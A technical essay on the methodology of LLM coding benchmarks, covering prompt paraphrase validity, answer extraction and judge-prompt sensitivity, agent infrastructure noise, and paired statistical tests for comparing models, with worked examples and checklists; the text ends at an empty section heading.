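The most obvious error in a paraphrase is a missing requirement. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write up to three new versions of each problem in HumanEval and LiveCodeBench: one with vaguer words, one with a requirement removed, and one with typing and formatting errors.

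One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. For n = 5 and k = 4, the answer is 18, the sum of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The version with less information leaves out the words "distinct positive". If the numbers didn't have to be distinct, five 1s would give a sum of 5. If they didn't have to be positive either, there would be no smallest sum, because negative numbers could make it arbitrarily low.

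GPT-5-mini was supposed to keep all explicit constraints in the vaguer version of the same problem, but it replaced "positive integers" with "positive numbers". Read literally, this allows fractions, so the sum can be arbitrarily close to zero. A model can still work out the intended meaning from the examples in the prompt, which include the answer 18, but it has to rely on them more than before.

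Removing a requirement from the description lowered the ten models' scores by about 12 points on HumanEval but only about one point on LiveCodeBench. The drop was smaller on LiveCodeBench because its examples, limits and format notes often repeat what the description says. Evaluators therefore need to be especially careful when rewording short descriptions.

Deleting a line from a prompt can change what a model does even when the correct answers stay the same. In a problem about the shortest route through a set of cities, GPT-5-mini deleted the line that limited road lengths to 10⁹. The tests didn't change, but the model being tested now wrote a correct program instead of a wrong one. Akli and colleagues think the large number, together with a warning about overflow, had led the model to a faulty shortcut. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. Either way, the two prompts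 aren't paraphrases, because they gave the model different information.

A change in the required output is harder to notice. For *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 18 prompts for each of 364 Python problems, deliberately leaving out the examples in the original descriptions. One problem asks for a function that writes a database query to select people in an age range. The original description includes an example query containing `age BETWEEN 20 AND 30`. All five tested models solved this version, but the problem became hard without the example. A model might reasonably write `age >= 20 AND age <= 30`, which selects the same people but fails a test that compares the text of the query.

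A paraphrase can cause trouble by adding ambiguity, as the request for a "Java script" in TREAT did, or by removing it. One HumanEval problem asks whether a list is in ascending order, and says to return False if the list has "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". It's unclear whether two equal numbers count as one duplicate or two. All five models failed on this wording. They did better on one of GPT-4's paraphrases, which says that no integer may appear "more than twice", as the problem's author meant. The paraphrase describes the task better, but it also makes the task easier. Such cases may be common, since Akli and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguities worth repairing in about 44% of benchmark descriptions.

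Finally, a paraphrase can add a hint. Tambon and colleagues deliberately added hints by writing prompts at three levels of detail, with six wordings at each level. For a function that returns the sorted unique elements of a list, the shortest prompt gives only that description. The next level adds that the function should turn the list into a set to remove duplicates, and the most detailed level includes the Python commands to use. The same programs are correct at all three levels, but at the most detailed level the model only has to put the instructions into code. Only the six wordings within a level are therefore paraphrases of one another.

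### Checking that two prompts are equivalent

A similarity score takes little enough compute to run on thousands of paraphrases, and it detects those that have changed the subject. It is much less reliable for small changes that matter. "At least twice" and "more than twice" share most of their words and will usually get similar scores, but they lead to different programs. A sound paraphrase with very different vocabulary may fail the check. The score also misses gradual changes if it compares only the text before and after each step, as in the procedure that Pan and colleagues used. In the worst case, two steps that each score 0.85 produce a text that scores only about 0.45 against the original.

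Human readers can tell "at least" from "more than", and they do find faulty paraphrases. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues had people check about 5,000 GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrases of instructions for general language tasks. The readers rejected 10% for a set of simple word tasks and 16% for a set of harder reasoning tasks. Current models probably make fewer mistakes.

Despite these faults, removing the rejected paraphrases hardly changed the model rankings, and Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary. That conclusion depends on the number of paraphrases. They averaged over roughly 200 per task, so each faulty one had little weight. If a score averages results from the original prompt and only two paraphrases, one faulty paraphrase accounts for a third of the weight. At rejection rates of 10% to 16%, at least one of two unchecked paraphrases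 would be faulty 19% to 29% of the time.

Human readers also miss things, especially if they have just read the original and fill in a missing requirement from memory. A better method is to give the paraphrase to someone who hasn't seen the original and ask for a list of everything the program must do. The evaluator can then compare this list with one made from the original.

A language model can do the same job at a larger scale. Akli and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to judge whether each new description contained only the intended kind of change. It approved 99% to 100% of the vaguer versions and 85% to 89% of the versions with a requirement removed. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept adjusting the instructions for GPT-5-mini until the judge approved more than 85%. Three researchers also examined a sample of 100 descriptions and agreed with the judge on 97% of them.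 Even so, the paper's example of a vaguer version changes "integers" to "numbers". The judge may miss the loss of a detail like this if it saw the problem in training or can infer the detail from the examples.

Running the reference solution catches practical mistakes. For instance, one of GPT-5-mini's versions renames a function from `intersperse` to `place_between`, and tests that call the old name would fail every correct answer. The run can't show whether the description has kept its meaning, because it doesn't use the prompt. The evaluator can also write the reference answer in the format the new prompt specifies and run it through the scoring program. If it fails, the prompt and the scoring program are inconsistent.

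A stricter test is to have a programmer, or a strong model that isn't in the comparison, write a solution from the paraphrase alone. If the solution fails, someone should check whether the paraphrase left out a requirement. The failure alone isn't enough to reject the paraphrase, since the problem may just be hard, and keeping only the wordings that one model can solve would favour similar models. A model may also solve the problem despite a missing requirement because it remembers the original.

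No single check is enough. Reading every template and testing the output format takes little time when there are only a few. A similarity score is mainly useful for sorting a large batch so that people can read the most doubtful paraphrases first.

### Who should write the paraphrases

If one model writes all the paraphrases, it and other models from the same developer may have an advantage, because they often learn from similar data and may handle each other's phrasing better. For this reason, Tambon and colleagues did not test GPT-4, which wrote their prompts. The precaution was incomplete because they still tested GPT-3.5, an older model from the same company.

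In TREAT, GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, graded the summaries and reviews, and was one of the 26 models ranked. This gave it no obvious advantage. It ranked tenth on code generation, where the templates came from other benchmarks, and between seventh and seventeenth on the six tasks that used its paraphrases. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ in many other ways and one of the three wordings always came from another source.

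Akli and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, since GPT-5-mini attempted the descriptions that it had made vaguer. On HumanEval, it solved 12 fewer of the 164 problems than with the original text, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 solved 11 fewer. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5-mini solved as many as before and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 12 fewer out of 1,055, a difference that could easily be chance. If models had a large advantage on descriptions they had rewritten themselves, it would probably have shown up here. An advantage of a point or two could have gone unnoticed, and that would be enough to reorder models with similar scores.

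Testing whether models do better on paraphrases written by their own family requires paraphrases from at least two families, with every model answering all of them. Suppose model A leads model B by four points on prompts written by A's family but ties with B on prompts written by B's family. If this pattern holds across several prompts from each family, the choice of writer is affecting the comparison. Prompts written by people or by a third family would then be a fairer basis for ranking the models.

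Having people write the prompts removes this problem, but the results still depend on wording. Mizrahi and colleagues also tried 7 to 12 human-written instructions per task, all created after the models' training, and the models' rankings still changed from one instruction to another.

### Which wordings belong in the set

Which wordings to use depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A public ranking should not depend on which competent evaluator wrote the prompts, so it makes sense to use templates that any such evaluator might have published. The three generation templates in TREAT are a small sample of these, although they differ in more than wording.

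A company choosing a coding assistant cares more about what its own programmers type. Real requests are often short, incomplete and full of typing errors, so a representative sample of them won't be a set of paraphrases. Akli and colleagues mention an earlier project, NLPerturbator, that derived 18 kinds of variation from developers' data. Artificial changes may not resemble real requests. Akli and colleagues' judge rated only 61% of the LiveCodeBench descriptions with a missing requirement as ones a developer might plausibly have written.

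The company could test a sample of real requests as they are, but it should report results on incomplete requests separately. A model that does well on incomplete requests may be good at guessing what people mean, which is useful but different from coping with a new wording. To study wording alone, the company can build complete templates from the phrases its programmers use.

There is no complete list of equivalent wordings to sample from, and no obvious way to decide how much each should count. A random procedure sets these weights by default. The loop that Pan and colleagues used gives each operation an equal chance, so unusual punctuation counts as much as ordinary rewording. The resulting prompts are useful for testing whether a model breaks when the layout is strange. They are less suitable for ranking models, because prompts that nobody would write can determine which model ranks first.

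### A checklist and an example

1. Decide which wordings the result should apply to, and state this in the report of the evaluation.
2. List everything the original template requires, including the programming language, the form of the program, the function's name and arguments, and the format of the reply.
3. Keep any text that the scoring program depends on the same in every version, unless the format is part of the experiment.
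4. Get paraphrases from at least two sources, preferably people or models outside the comparison, and record who wrote each one.
5. Fill every template with a few problems for each task and programming language, and read the complete prompts. Some mistakes, such as "Java script", appear only then.
6. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original to list the requirements of each paraphrase, and compare the lists.
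7. Put a reference answer into the requested format and run it through the scoring program.
8. Repair or reject faulty wordings before testing the models. Don't drop a wording later because a model scored badly on it.
9. Publish all the wordings, including the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them.

The table applies this to a template for code generation. In each case, the problem's description follows the instructions.

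| Wording | Acceptable? |
|---|---|
| "Write the Python function described below. Use the given name and arguments. Reply with one Markdown code block that contains only the function." | Yes |
| "Below is the description of a Python function. Implement it with the name and arguments given there. Your reply must be a single Markdown code block with nothing in it except the function." | Yes |
| "Please implement the following Python function, keeping its name and arguments as they are. Answer with just one Markdown code block, containing the function and nothing else." | Yes |
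| "Write a Python program that does what is described below. Reply with a Markdown code block, and make sure your code handles empty lists." | No |

The unacceptable version makes four changes, though it reads like a casual paraphrase. A "program" might read its input from the keyboard, whereas the tests call a function. The model can choose another name for that function, and it may add sample calls that interfere with the tests. The remark about empty lists is also a hint, which would help most on problems whose tests include an empty list.

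## Keeping extraction, scoring and agent software from distorting the comparison

A prompt template can become ambiguous when a program fills it in. TREAT's template said "write a {lang} script", so when the program replaced `{lang}` with "Java", the prompt asked for a "Java script". Gao and colleagues report that the answers in JavaScript failed every test.

If only one of the three wordings had this fault, it could lower a model's Java score by up to a third. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 60.6% in Python, and two thirds of that is 40.4%, close to its actual Java score of 41.1%. DeepSeek-V3 scored 20 points lower in Java than in Python and fell from fifth place to seventeenth.

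Gao and colleagues think most models do better in Python because their training data contains more of it. That may explain the small gaps, but only six of the 26 models scored at least 10 points lower in Java, and those six could evidently write Java. When they translated HackerRank programs between the two languages, none scored more than about four points lower translating into Java than into Python, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B scored higher translating into Java. This isn't conclusive, because a translation prompt supplies a working program to follow. Separate Java scores for each prompt wording would show how much of the gap came from the mistake.

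### Good answers that get no credit

Models often add things the prompt didn't ask for, which can make a correct program fail its tests. TREAT's code generation tests send input to a program and check what it prints, so a usage example that prints its own result adds an extra line and can cause a failure. Gao and colleagues saw models add such examples or ignore the required code template, and say that some scores understate the models' coding ability as a result. Calling the function directly and checking its return value avoids the problem with extra output.

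Cutting a reply short can distort scores even more. For code summarisation, TREAT kept only the first sentence of each model's answer, to match the human descriptions. This penalises a model that puts reasoning before its summary. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 23.0% on Python summaries, just above the minimum of 20%, but between 83% and 87% in each of the other nine languages. Gao and colleagues attribute the low score to the cut. If o3-mini had done as well in Python as in the other languages, its overall score would have been about 86% instead of 79.5%, and it would have ranked fourteenth instead of twentieth.

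Length limits can also cut off a reply before the answer appears. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators usually cap the number of tokens in a reply. Gao and colleagues allowed 16,384, or the model's own maximum if that was lower. Pan and colleagues kept the much lower limits of the benchmarks they reused: 100 tokens for input and output prediction and only 30 for defect detection. A limit of 30 leaves room for little more than a label, so if a new wording leads the model to explain its answer first, the label may never appear, and the resulting drop in accuracy will look like sensitivity to wording.

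Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they need a higher token limit. When Pan and colleagues tested one, they allowed 2,048 tokens for the reasoning and raised the limit for input and output prediction to 300 to avoid cutting off answers. An evaluator who applies one small limit to every model may therefore be comparing how briefly they reason.

The score also depends on how the evaluator counts the unfinished replies. Suppose a model solves 110 of 200 problems and runs out of tokens on 20. Its score is 55% if those 20 count as failures and 61% if the evaluator drops them. Counting them as failures is usually better, because the model may run out of tokens mostly on hard problems. The evaluator should record why each reply ended, then rerun the unfinished ones with twice the token limit. If many then succeed, the original limit was too low for a test of coding ability.

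### Finding the answer in the reply

For code generation and translation, TREAT first uses a program to look for code fences, the lines of three backticks that mark the start and end of a block of code. If a reply contains exactly one block, the program extracts it. Otherwise, the reply goes to a second language model. This pattern matching is predictable and easy to check, but it ignores what the block contains. If a reply fenced only a command for installing a library and left the solution outside, the program would extract the command and the second model would never see the reply.

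Extraction for input and output prediction also starts with simple patterns. If they fail, GPT-4o-mini puts the answer into a standard form. The evaluation program then inserts the answer into a line of code that checks it. If the correct answer is the text `"12"` and the quotation marks are missing, Python compares text with a number and marks the answer wrong. GPT-5 scored 100% on these tasks in Java and 95.7% in Python. Gao and colleagues attribute the general gap between the languages largely to the way models write strings and other values in Python, so the points GPT-5 lost may have little to do with how well it follows a program.

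A second model can extract code from untidy replies, but it may pick a discarded draft instead of the final solution. It may also silently repair the code, for example by adding the last bracket to a reply that was cut off, adding a missing import or correcting a misspelt variable. The score would then include some of the extractor's work. Models with tidy replies would get no such help, because their code never reaches the extractor. Gao and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened in TREAT.

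Evaluators can prevent most silent repairs by asking the second model for the first and last line numbers of the solution and having a program copy those lines. If the second model returns code instead, a program can check that the same text appears in the original reply. It's also worth testing the extractor on deliberately broken code, for example by deleting a bracket from each of 50 correct programs and putting them in replies without code fences. If any of these programs works after extraction, the extractor has repaired it.

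### Does rigid scoring explain prompt sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring methods that reject correct answers in an unexpected form. They tested seven models on six benchmarks of general knowledge, reading and mathematics. For each benchmark, they used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format, and they ran the models at temperature 0.

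They scored the results in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option the model gave the highest probability, regardless of what the model would have written. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counted the words an answer shared with the reference answer. The lenient method gave the question, the reference answer and the model's written reply to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which judged whether the two answers meant the same thing.

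On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 model ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under rigid scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the lenient method. The models' order was also more consistent across templates under the lenient method. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

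| Benchmark | Models | Rigid scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

This is strong evidence that poor scoring can create prompt sensitivity, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was only 0.50 even with lenient scoring. With four models, a few changes in rank are enough to produce a low correlation, so the models may just have had similar scores.

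Hua and colleagues also had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which they take as a sign that the templates hardly matter. But for the other 27%, and for about a third of the MATH questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Average scores can stay steady despite this because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

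None of the six benchmarks involves code. The closest parallel is MATH, where the rigid method simplified mathematical expressions before comparing them, to recognise equivalent answers. Tests similarly accept any code that behaves correctly, whatever its variable names or algorithm. If the parallel holds, switching to a language-model judge would do little to steady scores for generation, repair or translation. Vulnerability detection scores are more at risk of distortion, because the answer is a label that has to be extracted from the reply by pattern matching.

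Tests don't protect against faulty extraction, though. To find out how much extraction contributes to prompt variance, an evaluator can save the replies and score them twice, once with strict extraction and once with lenient extraction. If the score gap between two prompts disappears under lenient extraction, the prompts mainly changed the form of the replies.

Counting unusable replies gives a rough version of the same check. Suppose a model scores 60% with one prompt, where 2% of its replies contain no usable code, and 52% with another, where 11% contain none. Among usable replies, it solved 60/98, or 61.2%, with the first prompt and 52/89, or 58.4%, with the second, so the gap shrinks from 8 points to 2.8. This assumes that the unusable replies would have been correct as often as the rest, which may be too generous if the model tends to break the required format on hard problems.

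### Whether a format error is the model's fault

Pan and colleagues checked whether extraction could explain why their reworded templates changed scores and rankings. They inspected a sample of extracted answers by hand, found a few cases the extraction code didn't handle, fixed the code and reran it on the replies. Simple bugs are therefore unlikely to account for most of their results.

In rare cases, a model used the wrong tags around its answer. Pan and colleagues counted these errors against the model because it hadn't followed the instructions. That is reasonable, but their templates deliberately changed the tags and punctuation, so some of the prompt variance they measured may reflect how well models copy an unfamiliar layout. Counting these errors for each template would show how much.

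Inspecting the extraction code also can't recover an answer that the token limit cut off. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, rankings were by far the least consistent on defect detection, the task with the 30-token limit. Missing labels could be one reason, but guessing is at least as good an explanation, because the task had only two possible answers and the accuracies they give as examples lie between 42% and 58%.

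Format errors can change scores by much more than the differences between models. In the tests by Shibaev and colleagues, SWE-agent-LM-7B, the checkpoint that often replied in an agent's format, scored 5.9% on method generation, while the model it was trained from scored 52.9%. The checkpoint is unlikely to have lost nearly all its ability to write methods. OpenHands LM 32B, which also sometimes failed to follow the instructions, fell from 47.4% to 13.9% on repair but rose from 64.1% to 66.6% on generation.

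Whether unusable replies should count as failures depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that passes replies straight to another program needs the right format every time, so it should count them. A researcher who wants to know whether training has damaged a model's coding ability needs to separate formatting failures from coding errors. Reporting the strict score together with the share of unusable replies serves both purposes.

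### When another model gives the grade

Summaries and code reviews have no tests to run, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. The wording of the judge's prompt can change the scores even if the answers stay the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, measured this on a benchmark of harmful requests. Six models each answered 400 requests once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same answers with 12 different prompts.

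The share of DeepSeek-V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the judge's prompt. Some of the prompts differed in method as well as wording, for example by asking the judge to examine each claim separately. But the share still varied by up to 20 percentage points among prompts that differed only in wording.

The rankings were more stable than the scores, because a stricter prompt usually raised most models' rates together. Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree on half, averaged 0.89. Models with similar rates still changed places. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with one prompt (7.9% to 5.8%) but a lower rate with another (15.0% to 16.8%).

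*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judge models on summaries, conversations and answers to questions, giving each judge an original prompt and four paraphrases. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across these prompts, agreement between the grades averaged 0.40 over the judging tasks in the paper's main table, although its text gives 0.24 overall. Repeating the same prompt gave 0.89, and people who received the same paraphrased instructions reached 0.80.

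They also ranked four models with each of the five judge prompts. On summarisation, their closest task to code summarisation, Kendall's tau between the rankings averaged 0.64. It averaged only 0.18 for the correctness of answers to factual questions, where one model's rank ranged from first to fourth. On one of the conversation tasks, the ranking was the same with every prompt. Each ranking used 100 examples, so models with similar grades could easily switch ranks.

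Neither study includes coding tasks, but TREAT's review scores look especially vulnerable to this problem. GPT-4o grades the reviews from 1 to 5, and the average grades of all 26 models lie within about a quarter of a point of each other. A small change to the judge prompt that favored one style of review could reorder much of the list. In TREAT's summary task, the judge may give higher grades to longer and more complete text, which could explain why the human-written descriptions scored 44.6%, well below the weakest model's 64.2%.

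These results also qualify the advice from Hua and colleagues to use language-model judges, because scores that stay steady across 12 test prompts can still change when someone rewrites the judge's instructions. Hua and colleagues varied the prompt for the model being tested but kept each benchmark's judge prompt the same. They tried a second judge model on ARC-Challenge and got nearly identical results, but deciding whether a short answer matches a reference is easier than grading a review.

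The obvious remedy is to grade the same saved answers with several judge prompts and average the results. On three datasets, Subasic and colleagues found that grades from the original judge prompts had correlations of 0.42 to 0.49 with human ratings, while averages over five wordings had correlations of 0.54 to 0.55. They didn't test averaging five grades from the same prompt, so some of the improvement may come from repeated grading. Yes-or-no verdicts don't look like a solution, since they were no more consistent than grades after correcting for chance agreement.

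### Agents add more settings

An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold. The scaffold determines which tools the model can use, how much of a file or error message it sees, how many turns it gets, and what happens when the conversation grows too long. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, each with its own software environment and tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists results for combinations of model and agent, such as a model with Claude Code or Codex CLI, because the choice of agent can affect the results.

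If model A runs in its developer's scaffold and model B runs in another, the gap between their scores can't be attributed to the models alone. Running both in the same scaffold is better, but that scaffold may suit one model more than the other. Suppose A scores 60% and B 55% in one scaffold, while A scores 52% and B 57% in another. Neither model is better in both, and a leaderboard that used only one scaffold wouldn't show this.

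The same caution applies to scores collected from different reports. Shibaev and colleagues took their SWE-bench Verified scores from the original papers and announcements. Training probably accounts for much of the 13 to 33 points the checkpoints gained, but differences in scaffolds or limits may have contributed.

The computing resources available to an agent also affect its score. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, a study by Anthropic, reports a gap of 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the fewest resources. If resources made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. It is also larger than many gaps between leading models.

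ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared six configurations. Giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to their solutions. With more than that, agents began to solve problems they had previously failed, so beyond some point extra memory makes the benchmark easier.

Two evaluators can specify the same amount of memory but enforce it differently. According to rentierdigital's blog post *The AI Model You Chose Was Picked by a Server*, the service behind the Terminal-Bench leaderboard let agents briefly exceed their memory limit, while Anthropic's system stopped them as soon as they reached it. A short spike in memory use while installing a library could therefore end an attempt on Anthropic's system but not on the leaderboard's. Anthropic proposes specifying both a guaranteed amount and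 a higher hard limit, close enough together that the choice between them has no clear effect on scores.

Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's general approach. For version 4.0, its developers ran the problems with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that didn't affect the final results. This version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur because a model refuses the task or exceeds its output token limit, so evaluators still need to report these errors separately.

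A benchmark's name isn't enough to identify its problem set. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 problems, down from 74, with eight removed and 20 revised, so scores on versions 3.0 and 4.0 are not directly comparable. With 66 problems, a 6-percentage-point difference is about four problems.

One summary of Anthropic's work, *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, advises readers to be sceptical of differences below 3 points if the setup isn't documented. That is a sensible minimum, but documenting the setup isn't enough to make a small gap convincing. On 66 problems, a 3-point gap is two problems, and the standard error of a 50% score is about 6 points.

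Time limits can favour models that run on faster servers. If one model takes 40 seconds per turn and another takes 20, a one-hour limit allows at most 90 turns for the first and 180 for the second. This is fair if the comparison measures how much work each model does in an hour. For comparing ability, a limit on turns or tokens is better, with a generous time limit to stop attempts that hang.

The evaluator should set a rule for retries before seeing any results. A model with an even chance of solving each problem would score 50% with one attempt, but 75% if it could retry each failure once. Retrying only after a server fault is reasonable if the same rule applies to all models. The evaluator should define faults carefully, because an agent that runs out of memory may have chosen a wasteful method.

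### What to fix, vary and disclose

The most useful safeguard is to keep the complete replies, agent logs and error messages, so that an evaluator can correct extraction or grading without running the models again. The table covers the individual settings.

| Setting | Fix or vary | Disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Completed prompts | Fix for all models; vary the wording as planned | One full example for each task, wording and programming language |
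| Answer extraction | Fix; rescore the saved replies with a stricter or more lenient method | The code, any second model and its prompt, and the share of unusable replies for each model and wording |
| Output limit | Fix at a level that cuts off few replies | The limit, whether reasoning counts towards it, and the share of replies cut off |
| Judge model | Fix; check a sample with a second judge | The exact version, and whether it also appears in the ranking |
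| Judge prompt | Vary, with at least three wordings | Every wording and the scores it produced |
| Scaffold and tools | Fix; repeat close comparisons in a second scaffold | Name, version, available tools and maximum number of turns |
| Time limit | Fix | The limit and the share of attempts that reached it |
| Processing power and memory | Fix, with enough spare capacity to prevent accidental crashes | The guaranteed amount, the hard limit and how the system enforces it |
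| Retries | Fix the rule in advance | The number of retries for each model and the reasons |
| Refusals | Fix how they count | The number for each model |
| Benchmark version | Fix | Version number and any problems left out |

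## Testing whether one model beats another on the same problems

Two models that answer the same problems with the same prompt can still get different scores by chance. *Data noise* is the uncertainty from having sampled these problems and not others. *Prediction noise* comes from a model giving different answers to the same prompt.

Data noise matters whenever the claim goes beyond the problems in the benchmark. A benchmark of 200 programming problems, for example, is supposed to show how well a model handles similar problems. Data noise doesn't matter for a driving test with published questions, because a learner only has to answer those questions correctly.

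The law of total variance splits a model's noise into these two parts. Let A be the model's result on a randomly chosen problem x, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(A) = Var(E[A | x]) + E[Var(A | x)].

E[A | x] is the model's success rate on problem x over many attempts. The first term, the data variance, measures how much that rate differs between problems. The second, the prediction variance, measures how much the result varies between attempts at one problem, averaged over the problems.

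A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has only data noise, while a model with an even chance of solving each problem has only prediction noise. Both score about 50%, and with one answer per problem both scores have the same standard error. Averaging K answers per problem divides the prediction variance by K, which lowers the second model's standard error but leaves the first's unchanged.

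### Ten problems worked by hand

For the gap between two models, the variance is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models succeed and fail on the same problems. An unpaired comparison omits it and adds the two variances. In this invented example, each model's success rate on each problem is known.

| Problem | A's success rate | B's success rate | A minus B | A times B |
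|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.475 |

- **Model A:** The mean of its squared success rates is 0.55, so its data variance is 0.55 − 0.6² = 0.19. Problems 6 and 7 each have a prediction variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over the ten problems. The total is 0.24.
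- **Model B:** The same steps give a data variance of 0.20, a prediction variance of 0.05 and a total of 0.25.
- **Covariance:** The mean product minus the product of the means is 0.475 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.175.
- **Gap:** The paired variance is 0.24 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.175 = 0.14, compared with 0.49 for an unpaired comparison.

The paired variance of 0.14 consists of 0.04 from data noise and 0.10 from prediction noise. For each model alone, data noise is about four times as large as prediction noise. For the gap between the two models' scores, data noise is the smaller of the two, because most problems are equally hard for both models and that shared difficulty cancels. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, because the models' random choices are independent.

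For 200 problems with the same mix of success rates, the standard error is √(variance/200). A gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

| Comparison | Variance | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 0.49 | 4.9 points | 9.7 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 0.14 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
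| Paired, ten answers per problem | 0.05 | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |

An evaluator with one answer per problem from each model doesn't know the success rates but can still make a paired comparison. The difference between the two models' scores on each problem is 1, 0 or −1, and the variance of those differences estimates the paired variance directly.

The exact McNemar test checks whether one model beats another using only the problems that exactly one of them solved. If the models are equally good, each of these problems is equally likely to have been solved by either. Suppose that, out of 200 problems, model A alone solves 20 and model B alone solves 10. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so A's lead of five percentage points is not significant at the 5% level. With a split of 21 to 9, the probability falls to about 4%.

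*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of July 2026. The top two entries each solved 396 of the 500 problems. Both solved 378, neither solved 86, and each solved 18 that the other didn't. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √36/500, or 1.2 percentage points, while an unpaired calculation gives 2.6.

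### How large the noise usually is

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using their results on individual problems from many benchmarks. The main plots leave out pairs with very large performance gaps, because it is obvious which of those models is better.

For most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired gap was close to that of a single model's score:

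SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/N),

where p is the model's score and N the number of problems. An unpaired comparison of two similar models has a standard error about 1.4 times as large. On SWE-bench Verified, the rule gives 1.9 points for a model that scores 75%. Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring entries in the top thirty typically disagreed on 61 problems, which implies about 1.6 points, so the rule is slightly cautious there.

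Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, at least at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. Averaging several answers per problem can therefore make a test much more sensitive. His example is HumanEval, with 164 problems and models that score about 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
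| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing or averaging alone lowers the threshold by about three points. Together they lower it much further, because pairing removes most of the data noise and averaging removes most of the prediction noise.

A second example compares two training runs that started from the same model, with SWE-bench Verified scores recorded along the way. Model B stayed ahead throughout, but every score came from the same 500 problems, so its steady lead isn't evidence against data noise. An unpaired analysis couldn't distinguish the models, and a paired one put the gap at 1.7 standard errors, which is not quite significant. After Wang averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the gap was 3.5 standard errors, which would occur by chance about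 once in 2,000 comparisons. This shows that one training run was ahead over a stretch of training, which is a slightly different claim from one finished model being better than another.

Prediction noise can be larger or smaller than data noise. On CRUXEval, Wang found it larger at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, although the total noise hardly changed. Gu and colleagues put data noise on the same benchmark at about 1.5 points and prediction noise at 0.2 points. Their figures don't contradict Wang's, because they describe single models rather than the gap between two models on the same problems, and most of the models gave 100 answers per problem at temperature 0.2.

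Evaluators can measure both data noise and prediction noise if each model answers every problem K times, where K is at least two. The variance of the problem averages overstates data noise, because each average still contains some prediction noise. To correct this, evaluators can compute the variance of the K answers to each problem with K − 1 in the denominator, average it over the problems, divide by K, and subtract the result from the variance of the problem averages. The correction matters most for paired gaps, where the data noise may be small. When Wang left it out on a mathematics benchmark with five answers per problem, the estimates of paired variance were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 problems.

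### Repeated runs of agents

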